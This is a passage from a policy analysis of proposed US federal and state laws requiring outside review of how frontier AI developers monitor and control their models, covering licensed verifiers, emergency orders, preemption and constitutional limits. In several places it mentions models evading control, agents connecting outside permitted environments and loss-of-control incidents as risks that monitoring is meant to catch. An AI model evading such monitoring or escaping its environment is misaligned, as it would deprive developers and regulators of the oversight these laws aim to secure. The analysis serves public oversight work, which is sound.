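| Developer reports to the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion | By day 30 | By day 21 |

Simultaneous delivery makes it harder for a company to soften a report before officials read it, although the bill does not prohibit an IVO from showing the company a draft.

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a company monitors only 60 percent of its internal agent sessions. On 15 March the company replies that it will monitor all of them by the end of June. The IVO then has until 22 March to give its opinion, which is enough time to judge the plan but not to test whether it works. If coverage is still 60 percent in July, the company's statement has proved inaccurate, and the IVO must file a supplemental report within a week of determining that. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at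 any time to reproduce a finding, check a fix or follow up on a critical safety incident.

The bill does not clearly require the company to fix anything. The company must describe its response, and it can be fined for missing a deadline or misrepresenting what it has done. But it could meet those duties by truthfully answering that it would change nothing. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap.

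The government's strongest power would be an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The Secretary could issue one only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", so poor monitoring alone would not be enough. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO determines that the risk exists, so, like OpenAI's 35-second figure, they don't include the time it takes to notice the danger.

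### How much risk is acceptable

All of the IVO's work depends on how the bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which is mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control.

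Analysts might expect a model to produce $100 billion in benefits, with a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes. Better monitoring that cost $50 million and halved the chance of disaster would save $10 billion in expected losses, 200 times its cost. The definition would not require that monitoring because the model has already passed, and it lets a company leave more risk in place when a model's expected benefits are larger.

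The definition would also require the IVO to forecast a model's benefits, probably starting from the company's own projections, and weigh them against deaths. Safety researchers have little training in this. The bill does not account for who receives the benefits and who bears the risk. Shareholders and customers might gain most of the value of a model that endangers people who never use it.

Weighing benefits is still reasonable, because no developer can reduce the risk to zero, and a rule that ignored benefits could block a model that would prevent more deaths than it caused. The word "ensure" also allows a cautious IVO to conclude that mitigation fails the test when the estimates are too uncertain to show that benefits exceed risks. The definition might even be strict for an experimental model with no customers, unless the IVO counts the value of products the company hopes to build later.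 The Under Secretary could settle some of this in the minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill as written gives an IVO very little guidance on how much monitoring is enough.

### Who answers for a bad assessment

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan, or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make.

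That exception rewards IVOs for reporting problems. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, so that they could later point to the one that mattered. Even after a disaster, an official would have trouble proving that an IVO had been too lenient. An IVO's estimate that a model had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe could have been right even if the model then caused one.

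Victims would have very little recourse against an IVO. The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic losses unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost its computer systems could not recover its property losses from an IVO, however careless the assessment had been. Without some protection, small research groups probably could not afford to assess models capable of billion-dollar damage. But the bill has few penalties for carelessness besides the loss of a license. It forbids IVOs to knowingly make misrepresentations in their reports, yet its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers.

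### New York's verifier

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Senate, introduced a bill in May 2026 to add outside review to the act. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require a large developer to hire a third-party verifier every year to report on whether it had followed its framework. The verifier would not judge whether the framework was strict enough, but it would have three tasks that the federal auditor lacks.

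The verifier would identify places where the framework needs "additional clarity and detail" before anyone can assess compliance. For instance, it could object to a promise of merely "appropriate" monitoring. It would also check whether the developer had legal grounds for the redactions in its published documents. No outside reviewer has this job in Illinois.

Finally, the verifier would compare its findings with what the developer has told the public and the government about catastrophic risk. This comparison might be the most useful of the three for an outsider interested in dashboards. If a developer announced that it monitors all its agents, the verifier could check that claim against the logs, even if the developer had not promised such monitoring in its framework. The bill gives the verifier any materials "reasonably necessary" for its work and lets the state office that oversees developers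 define the required access in more detail.

Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake in them. After that, they could choose only a state-accredited verifier. The office could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at a developer for a period after leaving the verifier. The office and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report on request, and the verifier, rather than the company, would publish the summary. Fines would reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

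### The case for government reviewers

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The point about clearances is strong for some risks, because a tester who cannot read classified material on biological weapons or foreign hacking may not know which of a model's answers are dangerous.

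His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. Developers would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

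The NSA would also need enough staff, since a backlog could let a company release a model unreviewed. The agency would review a model only before its release or a major update, and would examine what the model can do rather than how the company monitors it. The review would not cover models that a company never releases.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner commentary on the June draft, makes the opposite case, for licensing private verifiers instead of simply paying the government to run tests. It argues that adequate tests do not exist yet, that researchers must develop them quickly, and that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A license backed by a right of access would help these groups get it, though it would not give their staff security clearances.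 Congress could reasonably adopt both approaches, with the NSA testing for weapons and cyber capabilities and IVOs examining how companies monitor and control their models.

### The audits that California and New York dropped

Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have listed any failures to comply and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff had the power to ensure compliance. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same language about senior staff.

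SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The bill described its audit as a compliance check, but an auditor could not have checked compliance with those duties without considering whether the safeguards were good enough. The same kind of audit is much weaker in Illinois, where companies largely set their own standards.

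In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He did not object to the audits. OpenAI had opposed the bill because it wanted federal rules instead of state ones. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks.

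Lawmakers were more cautious the next year. California lawmakers dropped the audits from SB 53, although the 2030 start date would have given auditors more than four years to develop methods. New York lawmakers also removed an annual audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025. The best argument for waiting was that companies would be paying for audits that had no agreed standard, and might use a weak audit to reassure the public. But nobody has much reason to develop a standard for audits that no company has to buy, and in the meantime the public depends on what companies choose to disclose.

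California may consider a bill from State Senator Josh Becker. It would require major developers to devote a set share of their research to safety, report the amount publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Newsom's expert group has also recommended mandatory verification.

### The fight over state law

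Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that third-party auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model under Anthropic's draft, which would be slower than using the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

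On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline includes evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, and risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban superintelligent AI, objects that slowing development is not enough, because even with better audits companies would still be building systems that nobody can control.

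The main dispute is over what happens to state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about existing laws, but Saxena reports that Trahan's office says the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If so, Illinois could lose its audit around the time it begins in 2028, and New York could not adopt S. 10373.

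Supporters want a single national standard. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, contrasted this with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed something that could pass.

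Critics had attacked the same idea in the June draft, which would have overridden some state laws for three years. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejects any attempt to restrict the states, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that states have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The bill introduced in July covers fewer subjects, but its limits on the states do not expire.

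Trahan has since moved toward the critics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. She published a summary on 19 November but still had not released the new bill's text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

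A federal minimum would leave stronger state audits in force, but someone would have to decide which audit is stronger. The Illinois audit covers more of a company's duties, while the FRONTIER Act gives the auditor better access. A company might have to undergo both.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would also set a minimum. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, a Utah Republican, promises "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The sponsors are still taking advice on the text. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead model testing.

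### What the new Congress means for the bills

Bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number, needs new cosponsors and starts again in committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a package that could include it. If that fails, the version reintroduced in January may well be Trahan's, since Democrats will control both chambers. New York's legislative term ends with the year, so unpassed bills there also have to start over.

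Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He opposes letting federal standards limit what states can require, so the July version of the FRONTIER Act seems less likely to pass unchanged.

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, considers 60 votes possible but an override very difficult at the current level of public concern. He suggests attaching measures to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway. He thinks measures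 such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and shutdown powers might attract large majorities in both parties, but he does not name audits among them.

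## Whether courts would allow such a mandate

American courts would probably uphold a law that lets outside reviewers inspect a developer's monitoring logs and report factual findings to a government agency. They would be less likely to uphold a law that made the developer publish its own opinion of how dangerous its models are. No court appears to have ruled on a mandatory review of AI safety monitoring, so both predictions rest on cases about other businesses, including social media companies, hotels and pesticide makers.

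### Facts and opinions

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech the law requires. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under that precedent, the government can usually require a factual, uncontroversial statement about a company's commercial offer. For other commercial speech, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

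Developers would rely on two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In one, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report to the state twice a year on content moderation. Platforms had to say whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and four other categories, and how many posts they had flagged in each. California called this a transparency measure, but the court concluded that the reports would reveal each company's opinions on disputed political questions. It blocked the requirement to report counts as well as definitions, because the law sorted the counts into the same disputed categories. Requiring numbers would therefore not be enough by itself to protect a mandate from being blocked.

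In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that required online businesses to assess whether a new product might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk before launch. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), the ruling casts doubt on other laws that require risk assessments, including laws about AI.

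That reading may be too broad. The Ninth Circuit distinguished a California privacy rule under which companies report how many people asked them to delete or correct their data, which it regarded as purely factual. It added that a duty to measure certain risks and disclose them to the government might be acceptable. The problem in *NetChoice* was that the risk consisted of children seeing disfavored speech. The share of agent sessions that a company monitors has nothing to do with disfavored speech, although some safety metrics do. A refusal rate for requests about political misinformation would run into the same objection as the reports in *X Corp.*

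The best guide is a newer case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which the same court ruled on two California climate laws on 9 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court allowed the state to require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. It treated those figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But it found that California probably could not make companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of the financial risk they face from climate change. The risk assessments required predictions about future laws and lawsuits, and value judgments about how a company should respond.

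The table applies these rulings to figures that an AI law might require a developer to report. All the results are inferred.

| Required figure | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's own agent sessions monitored | A company's own emissions | Allowed |
| Number of times an agent connected to a computer outside its permitted environment | A company's own emissions; counts of privacy requests | Allowed |
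| Incidents on customers' systems that the company does not run | Suppliers' and customers' emissions | Doubtful |
| Number of model answers containing "misinformation" | Content reports in *X Corp.* | Blocked |
| The company's estimate of the chance that its model causes a catastrophe | Climate risk assessments | Doubtful |

An incident count could move from the second row toward the last, depending on how the statute defines an incident. If the statute requires companies to count unauthorized connections, an engineer can do so from the logs. But part of the Illinois definition covers events that "materially increase catastrophic risk", and someone has to form an opinion about each of those. Legislators who want a count to survive a court challenge should define the event by what the model did.

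Developers could also argue that the climate ruling does not extend to monitoring figures. The court accepted the emissions figures as commercial speech partly because investors use them, while monitoring figures mostly concern danger to bystanders, who buy nothing from the company. A state could reply that a hospital choosing an AI supplier, or an investor in one, has good reason to care whether the supplier can control its agents. But according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Bennett dissented in part because he did not think that emissions figures become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

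The court rejected California's argument that the emissions reports would prevent misleading advertising because, Morrison Foerster notes, the record had too little evidence that companies routinely misled anyone. A legislature planning an AI audit could avoid this problem by holding hearings on specific safety claims that turned out to be false. It should also make the law's clauses severable, so that a court can strike one and keep the rest. The emissions reports that the court allowed are still at risk if the trial judge decides that they cannot stand without the ones the court rejected.

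### Public and confidential reports

California pointed out in *NetChoice* that the companies' assessments would stay confidential. The Ninth Circuit answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads a report, though it accepted that confidentiality might reduce the burden on the company. Confidentiality also weakened the state's case by making the reports less useful for informing the public.

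An AI law could instead aim to help officials enforce safety commitments and help legislators decide whether to change the law. A confidential report serves that aim well. But a report that no customer or investor will see is harder to describe as commercial speech, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to the requirement to produce it. A company could make this argument against the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk that California and Illinois require, since they are confidential and summarize the company's own risk assessments.

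Using an outside reviewer avoids part of the compelled-speech problem. If the auditor decides whether the monitoring is adequate, the law does not force the developer to express a view. The developer only has to hand over records it already keeps, which raises questions about searches more than about speech. Illinois partly gives up this advantage by making the developer post the auditor's report on its own website. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped California from forcing a utility to put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A developer could compare a critical audit report to that newsletter, although an audit of the company's own conduct is much closer to an ordinary disclosure. Having the state or the auditor publish the findings would remove this objection.

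These Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts in Illinois or New York, which may be more lenient toward such mandates. Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) says that the Supreme Court has increasingly signaled that it regards all compelled corporate speech as commercial, but that the Ninth Circuit did not take that approach.

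### Lawsuits over AI laws so far

No developer appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois SB 315 by the end of November 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and a company might prefer not to sue until it faces an audit or penalty.

The lawsuit most likely to affect such mandates concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, filed it in December 2025. According to the National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), the company claims the law compels speech and destroys trade secrets without compensation. The trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and the company appealed.

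Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the level of scrutiny matters more than whether AB 2013 survives. The trial court used intermediate scrutiny, SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, and California wants the lenient *Zauderer* test. A broad ruling for the company could threaten the disclosure requirements in all three frontier AI laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win, but he warns that repeated requests for injunctions could lead to AI laws being suspended and revived unpredictably.

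The appeals judges heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they seemed skeptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosures about drug prices and climate change. They had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Even a clear win for California would only partly settle whether courts would allow a mandate to disclose safety frameworks, because a summary of training data describes what a company did, while a safety framework also describes what it expects to happen.

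### Searches of company records

A developer might object under the Fourth Amendment to an auditor's request for its monitoring logs. The amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, but only by the government or someone acting for it, and an auditor whom the developer hires looks like a private contractor. Developers could respond by citing *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads because federal rules required some of the tests and encouraged others. Their argument would be stronger if the government licensed the auditor and received the findings.

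If the Fourth Amendment applies, the developer's best case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles made hotels keep a guest register and show it to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral person review a demand before they faced punishment. The Court did not object to the duty to keep the register, and it said the city could demand the records by subpoena as long as an owner could challenge the subpoena first.

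A legislature might try to rely on the exception for closely regulated industries instead. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court allowed police to inspect a junkyard without a warrant. It held that such inspections must serve a substantial government interest, must be necessary, and must be authorized by a statute that limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. But in *Patel* the Court counted only four industries that it had treated this way: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Frontier AI had no dedicated state statute until 2025, so a court would probably not add it to the list soon.

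An AI law doesn't need the exception if it lets a developer take a dispute to a judge before any penalty starts. This matters most for laws with daily fines. If the FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day accumulated during a 60-day court fight over access to logs, losing could cost $60 million, and few companies would risk that even with a good argument. Pausing the fines solves that problem, but a company could then use litigation to delay an embarrassing review. A short deadline for the judge to rule would help limit the delay.

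### Trade secrets

Monitoring logs can reveal how a developer trains its agents and where its defenses are weak. The main precedent on giving such secrets to the government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker objected to how the Environmental Protection Agency used and disclosed its safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for them if it takes them. The result depended on the law in force when the company submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the statute set out how the agency could use and disclose the data, so a company that submitted data anyway had no such claim.

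On that reasoning, a new audit law could set its own terms for future data. Developers would object that later cases limit *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court described *Monsanto* as a case about conditions on selling hazardous products and refused to extend it to raisins. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies had notice. A state would have to persuade the court that frontier models are hazardous products, as pesticides are, and that publishing developers' trade secrets does enough for public safety.

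These cases are much less of a threat to confidential review. A secret keeps its value when an auditor who must keep it confidential reads it, just as it does when a company's lawyers read it. The danger arises if the state promises confidentiality and a future legislature decides to publish what the state has collected. Illinois, for example, exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so a developer would have good grounds to expect them to stay private.

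### Private reviewers and public power

Courts might object to the FRONTIER Act's reliance on licensed private reviewers, because they have long been suspicious of laws that give private parties power over other businesses. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how a private body can lawfully take part in regulation. The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. A private nonprofit estimates how much money the program needs, and challengers argued that the nonprofit was effectively setting a tax. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3. The nonprofit advises the commission, which supervises it and makes the final decision.

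An AI reviewer who measures monitoring coverage and gives an opinion on it fits that description, provided that a government official decides whether the company broke the law. The official has to actually review the reports, because if an agency received 20 a year and approved all of them within a day, a company could argue that the reviewer was making the decisions. That risk would be greater under a law that prohibited a company from using a model until a private verifier passed it. Congress would then need to let the company appeal to the agency, and to give the agency enough staff to reach its own conclusion.

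It is less certain that courts would let private reviewers enforce rules than that they would let them give advice. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power to investigate and punish people without enough control by the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2025 and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*. States have more freedom to delegate such power because the federal limit on delegation applies only to Congress, though state constitutions have their own limits.

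### What legislators may do themselves

Congress can demand information, including from private companies, for a legitimate legislative purpose such as deciding whether to change the law. It can order an agency to report to it every year. It could also ask the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, to study whether the reviews work.

Congress cannot use its own officers to enforce the results of an external review. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a budget law that let the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit agency, determine spending cuts the president had to carry out. The Court held that he could not execute the law because Congress had the power to remove him. By the same logic, his agency could tell Congress that an AI developer leaves half of its monitoring alerts unread, but Congress could not give the agency the power to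 order the developer to read them.

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a congressional committee could not revoke a reviewer's license or veto an order suspending a model. The case concerned a law that let either chamber of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to let an immigrant stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights in this way only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress could still require an agency to wait, say, 60 days before a new auditing rule takes effect, which would give members time to pass a law blocking it. State constitutions determine whether state legislatures face similar limits.

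### State laws outside their borders

Even without a federal AI statute, courts can strike down a state law that interferes too much with commerce between states. In a separate suit filed in April 2026, xAI argued that a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems did this. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that xAI, which had its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, complained that Colorado was regulating development work done entirely elsewhere.

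*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, and nearly all the pork eaten there came from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it mainly affects conduct elsewhere. The California law treated local and outside farmers alike, and companies that disliked it could stop selling pork in the state.

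The comparison with pork is weaker for models that developers use only internally. A company can withdraw pork from sale in California, but an experimental model that never leaves a San Francisco laboratory is not on sale in Illinois. Illinois could reply that a model that escapes its developer's control can damage a hospital in Chicago as easily as one in Oakland. Its case would also be stronger if it made the review a condition of selling any frontier model in the state. California has the easiest case because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

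Congress can avoid this debate by passing a statute that overrides state law. A president cannot override state law by executive order alone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the task force still needs a constitutional or statutory ground for each case. xAI's complaint against Colorado cites White House orders criticizing state-by-state regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*. Those orders may support a political argument for one national rule, but they don't make the Colorado law invalid.

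According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the three-year ban in an earlier House draft would have covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban would very likely have covered a state duty to audit how developers monitor their own agents. States might object that Congress cannot simply order them not to legislate, as the Supreme Court confirmed in the sports betting case *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). The objection would probably fail, because Congress can give companies a federal right to be free of state rules, and the draft also set federal duties for developers.

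### A sample clause

Suppose Congress enacted the following clause, written here as an illustration:

> A large frontier developer shall, once a year, give a licensed reviewer access to its logs of internal model use and the alerts its monitoring tools produced. The reviewer shall report to the Department the share of agent sessions monitored, the number of alerts, how many of them a person examined, and whether the developer kept its published monitoring commitments. The developer may ask a judge to narrow a request, and no penalty accrues until the judge rules. The Department shall keep trade secrets confidential, decide for itself whether a violation occurred, and send the reviewer's four findings to Congress.

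The first three findings are counts or shares of the company's own activity, like the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit allowed. The fourth involves judgment, but the reviewer makes it by comparing the logs with a promise the company has already made. A developer would have a stronger objection if the clause made it certify that its monitoring "keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low", because that would be a prediction and a value judgment in the company's own name, much like a climate risk assessment.

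The judge's role meets the requirement in *Patel* because the developer can contest a request before it risks a fine. A court would still ask whether the request was relevant and reasonably limited. A request for six months of agent logs would be easy to defend, but one for every message employees sent in that period might not be. The clause promises from the beginning to keep trade secrets confidential, so the Department would need to remove them from what it sends to Congress or show them to members in private. Publishing them later could lead to a claim for compensation under *Monsanto*.

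*Consumers' Research* supports the division of work between the reviewer and the Department. Letting the reviewer shut down a model would put that division at risk, and letting a congressional committee do it would violate *Chadha*. Under the mandate as written, Congress receives four findings and can act on them by holding a hearing or writing a new law.

If Illinois enacted the same clause, with its own agency and legislature in place of the federal ones, the speech and search questions would hardly change. The developer could also argue that Illinois has no authority to inspect logs of work done in California, and the state would have a strong but incomplete response based on *Ross*. If Congress then passed the FRONTIER Act with its July limits on state law, the developer could ask a court to block the Illinois clause because of those limits, even if it were otherwise constitutional.

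## What legislators would be told

The sample clause above would send Congress four findings about each developer's monitoring. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state frontier AI laws require that much reporting to legislators. Under those measures, legislators would mostly receive a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. The reviewers' reports would go to the executive branch, and the only versions legislators could be sure of seeing are the redacted ones that companies post online.

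### What Congress would receive

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to report to Congress and the president by 1 January 2028, and every year after that. The report would contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents the office had reviewed. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the incident reporting system would be due in late August, so the first report would cover about four months.

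The bill defines an incident more broadly than California and Illinois do. It would count any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. Congress and the California Legislature could therefore receive very different incident totals for the same companies in the same year.

The Under Secretary would have to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Monitoring is arguably one of those mechanisms, so an official could cite that phrase to justify omitting a serious gap in a company's monitoring. The California and Illinois reports have exclusions for trade secrets and security, but not for risk prevention.

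Congress would also get a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on the market for IVOs. It would cover how many IVOs are licensed, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out, and how independent they are of the AI industry. The GAO would also recommend ways to protect that independence. Members might learn, for example, that only two IVOs exist and that both get most of their income from one client. They would not learn from this report that a developer leaves its alerts unread. On the same timetable, the first report would be due by March 2028, probably before any IVO had finished an assessment.

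Members of Congress would learn the most after an emergency order. Within three days of suspending or restricting a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to send four congressional committees the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment, with a classified annex if necessary. The committees would also be notified within seven days if the order ended or a court blocked it, and would get a twice-yearly report on the use of these powers. Congress would get a detailed account of a company's model once the government believed a catastrophe was imminent, but very little about weak monitoring that might have come before.

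Federal officials and participating state attorneys general, but not members of Congress, could challenge a redaction in the public version of an IVO's assessment. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the assessments themselves, apparently in full, so they might know more about a developer's monitoring than the chair of the House committee that approved the bill.

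The bill exempts the assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. But that act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could still ask the Commerce Department for the assessments, though it might have to negotiate over how to handle them.

### State legislatures and the European Parliament

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires three annual reports to the Legislature, starting in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services summarizes critical safety incidents, and the attorney general summarizes warnings from employees who work on safety. The Department of Technology recommends whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

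Under an earlier version of the bill, the attorney general would have published one summary of both incidents and employee warnings, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That summary has since been split. If an employee warns that a monitoring tool is failing, and the company later reports an incident that the tool missed, the two accounts will appear in separate documents with the names removed. A legislator may not realize that they concern the same failure.

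California officials may also send legislators individual incident reports and employee warnings, after they "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets. The provision allowing this does not mention the confidential quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, so legislators may never see them.

The first California report on incidents might list very few, or none, because the definition is so narrow. If it lists none, that could mean that the companies had a safe year, or that they had serious incidents that injured nobody.

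Illinois will start reporting later but could tell its legislators more. The Illinois General Assembly requires an annual report, starting in January 2029, that covers incidents, recommends changes to the law and includes any other information the emergency management agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The agency could use that last category to summarize what auditors found across the industry, though the first audits may not be finished in time for the first report.

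New York's Department of Financial Services will summarize its regulatory work in annual reports, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the department's new AI office will publish them starting in 2028, so legislators and the public will be able to read them. The department might be able to make these reports more useful by requiring companies to supply standard figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write rules under the amended law as broad.

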